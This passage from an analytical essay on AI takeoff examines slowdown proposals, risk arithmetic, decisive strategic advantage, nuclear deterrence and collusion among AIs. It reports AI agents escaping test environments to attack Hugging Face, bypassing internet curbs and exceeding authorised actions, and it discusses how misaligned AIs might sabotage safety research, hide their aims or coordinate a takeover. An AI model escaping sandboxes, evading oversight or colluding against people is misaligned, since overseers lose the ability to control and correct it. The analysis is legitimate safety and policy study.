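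AI could do much of the alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people might do it in a few years. This works only if those AIs are aligned. Extra time is therefore most useful while AI is good enough to help but still weak enough for people to check its work. A slowdown before that stage mostly gives human researchers more time, while a slowdown after it could give misaligned AI researchers more time to sabotage the work.

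Time also helps people outside the AI companies. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says that human slowness used to leave a gap between one model and the next, when researchers could test the new model and everyone else could adapt to it. Hammond fears that fully automated research will close that gap. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Zvi also quotes, would use a slowdown partly to give independent auditors practice at inspecting AI companies. People can also learn from weak systems that fail in public, as titotal argued.

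Slowing down can also add risk, because every extra month is another month with risky systems in use. Computing power keeps accumulating during a slowdown, so takeoff could be faster once it resumes. Rivals may also catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. That limits how long the United States could slow down alone, though a slowdown would also give China fewer advanced models to copy or steal. If American companies used the time to improve their security, their lead could grow.

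### The AI Futures Project's estimates

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes four ways for the US government to slow AI development:

- Stop companies from improving their most advanced models for a while, and have them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Require them to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish.
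- Let them use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research, which also delays the point at which an AI could secretly give its successor its own goals.
- Have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and set a limit on it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the last of these would work best if the assessors were competent, because it would reward safer designs as well as delay. In the group's illustration, a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The illustrative chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent with the limit in place.

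A few weeks earlier, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a much longer plan, *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They verify each other's compliance and require companies to publish their AI research. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world followed this plan.

| Estimate | Outcome | Conditions |
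|---|---|---|
| 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | An 18-month takeoff at full speed |
| About 40% | Irreversible AI takeover | The US limits each company's risk but stays ahead of China |
| Roughly 15% | Total catastrophe | A verified international slowdown, with superintelligence in 2040 |

These figures are judgments, and they can't be combined into a curve of risk against time. The 15 percent is for a world with far more openness and cooperation as well as more years, and "total catastrophe" may include disasters other than a takeover. The AI Futures Project offers the other two figures only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

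The 15 percent also depends on the world adopting this plan or something like it, and its authors put the chance of that at only 5 to 20 percent. If the chance is 20 percent and the risk of catastrophe without the plan is 60 percent, the overall risk is 51 percent. The plan would cut the risk by three quarters if adopted, but it lowers the overall estimate by only nine points.

### Danger per month and danger per step

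Whether delay helps depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far AI advances rather than how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore increases the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, unless people also learn something that makes AI safer.

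To combine the two, add up the hazard over the whole period. If this cumulative hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

$$P=1-e^{-H}$$

For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

Suppose that half of this 1.386 is state hazard and half is step hazard, or 0.693 each. If takeoff lasts twice as long and nobody learns anything, state hazard doubles to 1.386 while step hazard stays at 0.693. The total is 2.079, and the risk rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. If safety research also cuts both kinds of hazard to a quarter throughout, the total falls to 0.52 and the risk to about 40 percent. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

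| Length of takeoff | No safety gain | Hazard halved | Hazard cut to a quarter | Hazard cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| Twice as long | 87.5% | 65% | 40% | 19% |
| Four times as long | 97% | 82% | 58% | 29% |

If takeoff takes twice as long, safety research has to cut the hazard by a third just to bring the risk back to 75 percent. The risk also depends on how much of the danger comes from steps and how much from months of use. Doubling the length would leave the risk at 75 percent if all the danger came from steps, but would raise it to about 94 percent if all the danger came from months of use.

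How much a slowdown lowers someone's risk estimate depends on how high the estimate starts. With the same even split, a takeoff that is twice as long and has a quarter of the hazard cuts a full-speed risk of 10 percent to about 4 percent, but cuts a risk of 99 percent only to about 82 percent. Someone nearly certain of a takeover would therefore need to expect a far larger safety gain before a slowdown made the future look reasonably safe.

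The AI Futures Project says that a 40 percent risk limit lets each of three leading companies run an average risk of about 1 percent a month. That is right if takeoff still lasts 18 months. If the limit stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to keep its average to about 0.6 percent a month.

### Gan's model

In the table above, the safety gain is simply assumed. Gan, an economist, models how an AI company could produce it. At full speed, the company spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The hazard in any month is

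$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here *F* is AI capability, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The function *h* gives the state hazard, and *k* gives the step hazard for each unit of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

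Because AI speeds up research on its successors, progress is slow for a year and then very fast. AI covers the upper half of the capability range in about the last three months, which account for three quarters of the danger. At the hazard rate reached by the end, a single month would carry a risk of about 70 percent.

Gan also derived a figure for how much safety research lowers the risk from the AI Futures Project's example. The model represents the 40 percent case as a 12-month pause at the start, followed by the usual 18 months. To bring the risk down from 75 to 40 percent, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months of this research cut the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018 because the first models aren't very dangerous yet. The total is 0.511, which gives a risk of 40 percent.

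Under another plan in the model, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then follows the original development path exactly, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research until takeoff ends. Customers get no services for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received.

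Under this plan, the risk is 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent assumes that the productivity of safety research is 69 percent of its fitted value, so a month of ordinary research removes about 5.8 percent of later hazard. At the fitted value, the risk is 2 percent. Gan uses 69 percent because it's the lowest productivity at which the plan can keep the hazard to at most about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, with no stage of development arriving more than a year late. Below 57 percent, no plan can meet both limits. Between 57 and 69 percent, the model doesn't show whether any plan can.

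Gan's model takes the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent as inputs, so the fall from 75 to 8 percent is not independent support for them. It shows that if a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, a year of all-out safety research followed by heavy spending on safety could cut it much further. Gan says the numbers show what those judgments imply and aren't estimates.

The result also depends on whether early safety research still works on much stronger models. Yudkowsky expects many safeguards to fail together as AI becomes more capable, and the model allows for a mild version of this. If half the safety knowledge stops being useful during takeoff, learn-then-replay can work as promised only if research is more productive than the fitted figure. If none of it carried over to the most dangerous models, a year of early research would hardly help. The main calculation also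 assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the best human experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Someone who expects most of the danger after that point would get a higher estimate.

### When to slow down

The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with research. In Gan's main case, time is most valuable early. A year's pause in which the company moves its development budget into safety research lowers the risk most if it comes at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, and waiting adds little risk while models are weak. In the last two months or so, pausing with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk, because the company keeps using a dangerous model and there is little later danger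 left for new knowledge to prevent.

The two views are closer than they look. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time for the pause moves to about the ninth month. But pausing then instead of at the start lowers the remaining risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. Gan's pause also keeps the current model running. *How to pace the US frontier* says that developers who catch a model misbehaving should withdraw it until they have good safeguards. Withdrawing the model would make a late pause more attractive by lowering the state hazard during it.

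A slowdown can increase the risk of takeover if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's model, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety would then raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. The rule about using only older models for research would raise it to about 92 percent, because the rule adds most of its delay near the end, when using AI is most dangerous.

A one-year pause at the start would lower the risk to about 70 percent even if nobody learned anything, because the company would resume with four times as much computing power and spend less time at each dangerous level. This result depends on the assumption that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. Many people who worry about fast takeoff believe the opposite, since they expect hurried developers to test less and miss more. If they are right, the computing power that builds up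 during a pause would add to the risk.

### Stockpiled computing power

The AI Futures Project calls the computing power that builds up during a slowdown "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says that if an agreement to slow down collapsed after some years, companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the agreement began. They could then race through takeoff much faster than if nobody had slowed down.

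Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that how much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If takeoff would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented a runaway takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stockpile could cause the takeoff that people were trying to avoid. A tenfold increase in hazard raises a 99 percent risk by at most one point, but raises a 10 percent risk to about 65 percent. People with moderate estimates therefore have more reason to fear a failed slowdown than people who are nearly certain of disaster.

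*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that algorithms accumulate too. Under the plan, companies publish their new methods and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have what they needed to join the race.

*AI 2040* tries to solve this by making the build-up reversible. If the agreement fails, countries destroy the data centres built since it began. To make this possible, the data centres have remote switches or are placed where a rival can easily reach them. The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether a government would destroy much of its own economy. Kokotajlo accepted that governments might not if they thought the new AI was probably safe, and that they could be wrong. He still thought the world would be better off for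 having had several slower years.

Davidson suggests an agreement that allows better software but limits new data centres, which would take a long time to build if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to break safety methods more often than larger numbers of familiar AIs would. He wants spare computing power so that developers can use safer but less efficient designs.

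Some people concerned about AI once concluded that companies should advance quickly so that no stockpile of chips ever forms. If the best AI always needed most of the world's chips, no single discovery could suddenly produce thousands of superhuman AIs. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument on the grounds that racing would be suicidal while people are so far from solving alignment.

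Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, governments limited the computing power for AI development but couldn't see what companies did with it. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with advanced AI and alignment made little progress for several years. Then a new administration removed the limit, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. His team designed the exercises, so they are weak evidence about how likely this outcome is, but they show how a slowdown could last for years without making anyone safer.

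### Whether people act on warnings

The case for a slower takeoff relies on people noticing early failures and acting on them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested that assumption. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

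According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier. Zvi adds that models had access to a shared message board for months while OpenAI trained them, and that the company discovered this only because of the attack. The failure was a useful warning, but the same activity could have continued much longer if the agents hadn't attacked anyone.

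According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in its highest risk category for hacking.

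On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. This time the company stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

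These events count against the claim that companies will ignore every warning. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch, and its second pause was broader than its first. But the first pause didn't prevent another escape within weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to stop and when to resume. The August pauses were also much shorter than the slowdowns in the estimates above. Based on Gan's fitted figure, two weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 4 percent of later hazard, lowering a 75 percent risk to about 73.5 percent.

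In comments Zvi collected in August, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a leading company should be working on more capable AI. He thought that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Zvi didn't yet agree, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had promised to stop in certain circumstances, and told them those circumstances had arrived.

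In Kokotajlo's exercises, leaders often reverse course after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. Most of these exercises start only a few months before AI research becomes fully automated, so the players have little time to react. The Hugging Face attack came at an earlier stage of AI development, which gives people a better chance to act on the warning.

The failures people see may also be the less dangerous ones. Kokotajlo shares Yudkowsky's worry about AI that hides its aims, which is a core reason he wants years instead of months. The Hugging Face agents left a trail of messages and attacked a company that noticed, so researchers learn little about an AI that stays hidden by fixing what those agents did wrong. If researchers take the absence of visible failures as proof that their methods work, they may overestimate how productive safety research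 is.

In the earlier example, the risk at full speed is 75 percent. Doubling the length of takeoff lowers this to about 40 percent if people use the time well enough to cut the hazard to a quarter, but raises it to 87.5 percent if they waste it. If people are equally likely to do either, the overall risk is 64 percent. The slower takeoff is safer only if the chance that people use the time well is above about 27 percent.

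## How hard it is to gain a decisive advantage

A lead of a few months can give the front-runner very little power over its rivals or a great deal, depending on how fast everyone is improving.

### From months to power

Suppose that every competitor's ability doubles every *T* months. A front-runner that is *L* months ahead is then stronger than its nearest rival by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

If ability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the front-runner twice as strong. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as strong. The slower rate is close to the present one, since Epoch's estimate of twelvefold growth in effective compute a year means a doubling about every 3.3 months. (Twice the effective compute isn't twice the power to win a conflict, which is much harder to measure.)

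As long as growth is steadily exponential, the ratio between two competitors stays the same. Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the ratio increases if growth is faster than exponential. He said the worst case is a single leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever made that discovery could use it to find all the other improvements first.

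For an example of faster-than-exponential growth, take the earlier case in which *r* is 2, the first doubling takes four months and each later one is quicker. A rival follows exactly the same path four months later:

| Month | Front-runner's ability | Rival's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8.8 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 11.2 | 32 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 12.4 | 128 | 7.0 | 18 |
| 13.2 | 1,024 | 9.7 | 105 |

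The lead stays at four months, but the ratio rises from 2 to 105. If software then reaches its limit, the rival catches up four months later and the ratio returns to 1. The front-runner therefore has only those four months to make its advantage last, for instance by building machines or taking control of its rival's chips.

A team seeking a decisive advantage also has to be stronger than everyone else combined, not just its nearest rival. In a contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, so the team would need a lead of about 53 months if productivity doubled every four months, or 13 months if it doubled every month. A company with a hundred times the budget would need half as long a lead.

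A reader objected that an AI wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would probably seize the assets of a company that dominated the economy. He thought a sudden change in the relative value of resources was a more realistic danger. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 percent.

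### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. He accepted Christiano's prediction of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world in such a future.

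Kokotajlo argued from military history. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had an advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier equivalent to at least 400 points in chess ratings, enough to win about 90 percent of the time. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If technology advances 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be. If it advances 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years should be enough.

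Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machines secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could guard its secrets better, because it would have to protect one organisation for a few years instead of a whole economy for decades. It could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would then always know more than any competitor, even if the rest of the world made more discoveries in total.

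In his scenario, the front-runner starts a year ahead and its lead later narrows to six months. At ten to a hundred times the old pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, which reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is near the fast end of that range. (Kokotajlo says 15 to 150 years, which would require progress to be faster still.)

Some readers objected, as Hanson does, that a company hoarding its inventions would give up the income it needed to keep pace. Others replied that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search.

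In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later identified a different mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals find ten new ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

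He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If the leading project gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

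The same correction applies to the table above, where the ratio reached 105 because the rival got no benefit from the front-runner's progress. If both drew mostly on shared research, the rival would speed up too and the ratio would grow much less. A decisive advantage is therefore most likely when one company does much of the world's important research and keeps it secret.

Kokotajlo still thinks the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He also thinks a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Christiano had by then agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines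 a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it, probably after its own AIs have taken over the company.

### Whether defenders keep up

The front-runner's advantage also depends on what everyone else does with slightly weaker AI. Buterin made this argument in "My response to AI 2027", which Kokotajlo reposted with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the worse ending of AI 2027, the leading AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030 and then kills nearly everyone within hours. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters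 in people's buildings.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, quick tests that prompt infected people to isolate could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. In computer security, he expects developers to run the best bug-finding AI on their own code before release, which would leave attackers few flaws to exploit. To help people resist manipulation by AI, he wants them to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the AI trying to manipulate them.

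An AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly, though he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. This deterrence works only if the leading AI doesn't control every local security force, can't disable all of them at once by hacking, and hasn't persuaded nearly everyone that defences are unnecessary.

Kokotajlo agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, and that defenders would have a better chance if AI took longer to arrive. His main objection is that there may be no friendly second-strongest AI. By that stage, he expects the leading companies to have merged or the front-runner to have driven its rivals out of business. The best AIs would then all be working towards misaligned goals, and people would depend on them to build the defences. The AIs could fund many impressive projects and neglect the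 few that might stop them, and people wouldn't agree on whether this was suspicious. He adds that protecting France's power grid from hackers wouldn't be enough, because France would also have to defeat an army of robots from American and Chinese factories.

Kokotajlo thinks that even an aligned AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI. He expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

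Davidson was more optimistic in the discussion below the post. He argued that being six months behind shouldn't matter much if a takeover requires infrastructure that takes years to build. He also suggested that a company ask both its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that staff who already trusted the AI would draw that conclusion. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence keeps up with attack, delusions encouraged by chatbots had become a problem before anyone built an AI to talk people out of them.

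Buterin's argument is strong if the leading AI has independent rivals but much weaker if it has absorbed them, because the filters and software he describes help only if someone outside the leading AI's control can build them. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about these defences and still expect a takeover.

### How large the leads are

Leads between AI companies have been short. In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 4 all came out within three months in 2025 and had all begun to make progress on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The gap between countries is probably longer, about a year for China by the AI Futures Project's estimate. The formula turns these gaps into the following ratios:

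| Lead | If ability doubles every four months | If ability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, roughly the spread between the three companies in 2025 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months, probably too much for defenders according to Kokotajlo | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months, the AI Futures Project's figure for China | 8 | 4,096 |

At roughly the present pace, a company three months ahead has a useful commercial advantage but is nowhere near world domination. If progress sped up so that AI capability doubled every month, and the company kept its three-month lead, its AI would be eight times as capable as its rival's. Kokotajlo's correction suggests that this lead would shrink unless the company relied mainly on its own discoveries.

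Release dates are only a rough guide to who is ahead. A company may release a model late or keep it for its own use, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, so the best unreleased models may be further apart than the released ones. The number of chips also matters, since a rival whose AI is half as capable may still be able to do more with it if the rival has five times as many chips.

A company's AI can't automatically use the company's lead for itself. Staff can still restrict a misaligned model or switch it off, and the model needs control of the company's computers and money before it can use the lead against anyone else.

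A country can do more with a lead than a company can, because it already has an army, a police force and the power to tax or nationalise businesses, so Christiano's distinction between them is reasonable. But a country's lead in AI models isn't the same as a lead in weapons. The AI Futures Project's figure also estimates how long China would take to reach a fixed target, which is easier than catching up with companies that are still improving.

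The gap between closed and open models shows how far behind people are if they don't want to depend on a leading AI company, since anyone with enough chips can download and run an open model. Buterin concludes that trying to stop companies from releasing open models could be risky, and Kokotajlo agrees. The defenders Buterin describes can build with these models, but attackers can use them too, often after removing the safeguards. If the gap were small, many people would have access to capable AI, although most of them couldn't run nearly as many copies as a large company.

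### Nuclear weapons

A country with a large lead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that nuclear deterrence will limit what such a country can do, as long as its rivals can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of their own. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters the Russians care enough about.

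An attacker could remove this protection by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or building defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles. AI might help with each. For example, it could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines, or search satellite images for the trucks that carry mobile missiles.

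But the attacker has to find nearly every weapon. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance for each launcher. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 22 percent chance of destroying them all.

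The attacker can't test the plan in advance, and the defender can make the attack harder with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a leader who was convinced might not be willing to attack.

There may still be periods when a country is vulnerable. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. A fast takeoff could make such periods more likely by giving other countries less time to respond. Winter-Levy was particularly concerned about AI that analyses data a country already collects, since rivals might not notice the improvement, while millions of new sensors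 in the ocean would be much easier to notice.

Govind Pimpale, a policy researcher, thinks a large lead in AI could overcome these obstacles. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. He expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived the first strike.

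Pimpale's own figures suggest that this would be hard. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. When he illustrates a clear advantage for the attacker, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. He also looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also need large savings in manufacturing. He expects some savings there, because part of the work is done at desks and the high price of many components comes from design and testing.

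Countries may also misjudge how far ahead their rivals are. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles after the first Soviet nuclear test, which gave the United States physical evidence of the test. A country might have no such evidence that a rival had built superintelligence, so it might respond too late or prepare for an attack that wasn't coming. Horowitz (2026) suggests that countries less confident in their ability to retaliate are more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed.

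Nuclear deterrence is a serious obstacle for a country that wants to dominate the world, and for an AI that tries to do so through one country. It helps less against an AI that has gained influence inside several governments, because the victims might have nobody to retaliate against. Deterrence also depends on people keeping control of the weapons.

### Whether an AI would choose compromise

An AI that could take over might still decide it wasn't worth it. Barnett argues that war wastes resources and might fail, so an AI could do better by trading with people and other AIs under a shared system of laws. He adds that if people are weak, an AI can defeat them more easily but also has less to fear from leaving them alone. He also expects power to stay divided, because one person, company or country seldom holds more than 80 percent of anything important. He puts the chance of a catastrophic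 AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, but says it could be much higher in the very long run.

The more an AI would get from a compromise, the better its odds of winning must be before attacking makes sense. Suppose it would get 20 percent of the world's resources peacefully, while a war would destroy a tenth of everything and leave the winner with the rest. If the AI wants as many resources as possible and doesn't mind risk, it gets more on average by attacking when its chance of winning is above about 22 percent. If peace would give it 80 percent, that threshold rises to about 89 percent. An AI that valued each additional share of resources less than the last would need better odds in both cases.

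One critic replied that an AI planning to use the energy of whole stars might not care much if a war on Earth set it back 50 years. Another said that misaligned AIs might not expect a peaceful arrangement to last, because people might replace them with better-aligned models or a government might take their property once they became rich. An AI that expected its advantage to be temporary would have a reason to use it quickly.

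Barnett agreed that it would be difficult to transfer so much power peacefully within a few years, and found this objection stronger than most of the others. In response, he proposed giving AI systems legal rights and making institutions more flexible, so that AIs have less reason to revolt. This would mainly lower *A*, the chance that a misaligned AI tries to gain power. But an AI that cooperated only because it was too weak to take power might stop cooperating later.

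### Whether many AIs count as one

Barnett's expectation that power will stay divided depends on AIs acting separately. Grace makes a similar point in *Superintelligence 7*. The copies of an AI might together be far more capable than humanity, but the AI wouldn't have a decisive advantage if different people controlled the copies and used them for different purposes.

Kokotajlo counts all the copies of an AI as one mind. He told Rodriguez that if between one and five companies each ran a million copies of a few AIs, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. The copies would have the same values, so they might work together without negotiating. AIs from different companies might also resemble each other, because the companies use similar data and training methods.

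Barnett doubts that copies of an AI would automatically be allies. Developers adapt models for different jobs, which makes them less alike, and even identical copies could each want things for themselves, just as two people with the same taste in houses can fight over the same house. He also expects AIs to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would notice power becoming concentrated and could respond before any group became unstoppable. This response could fail if the AIs hid their cooperation or if people had come to depend on them too much.

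The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission. It is weaker evidence that they would cooperate to take over the world, because the agents were attacking one company during a test and many of them didn't join in.

In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden said that he, like Yudkowsky, expects misaligned superintelligences with different goals to be able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson asked why they would side with each other rather than with people. An AI that exposed a plot could ask for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make their promise of a reward believable. AIs planning to break the law would have more trouble trusting each other, just as revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win.

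The chance that one of the plotting AIs exposes the plot depends on how alike they are. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. If they are so similar that they all make the same choice, the chance is only 10 percent. Training more varied AIs could therefore make a secret alliance less stable, even if no individual AI became more trustworthy.

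Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but doesn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if people could avoid one by credibly promising AIs a large share of all future resources, he thinks they probably wouldn't. The AIs could also arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Once AIs were far more capable than people, people might not be able to tell whether an informer was exposing a real plot or trying to get rid of an honest rival.

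Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making such deals, and that people might never. But he pointed out that an AI might settle for much less than a large share of the future if extra resources were worth little to it, and that a few people could make that offer without the rest of humanity agreeing.

If the AIs did form an alliance, one developer's lead over the others would matter much less. Three companies could be within a month of each other, close enough that none could normally dominate the others, and people could still face an alliance of all three companies' AIs. That alliance would include the second-strongest AI, which Buterin wants people to use for their defence.

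## How far thinking is from building dangerous technology

Even an alliance of all the leading companies' AIs would need something physical, such as weapons, robots or people willing to help, before it could overpower anyone. If it had to invent and build the technology it needed, the size of the gap between thinking and building would largely determine how long people had to notice and stop it.

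### Why faster thought may not be enough

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which eight go on thinking and two on physical waiting. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes

$$\frac{8}{s}+2 \text{ years}$$

With thought 100 times as fast, that is 2.08 years. Making thought another ten times as fast saves only 26 more days, and no speed-up of thought can bring the total below two years. Cutting the physical waiting helps much more:

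| Speed of thought | 2 years of waiting | 1 year of waiting | 0.2 years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
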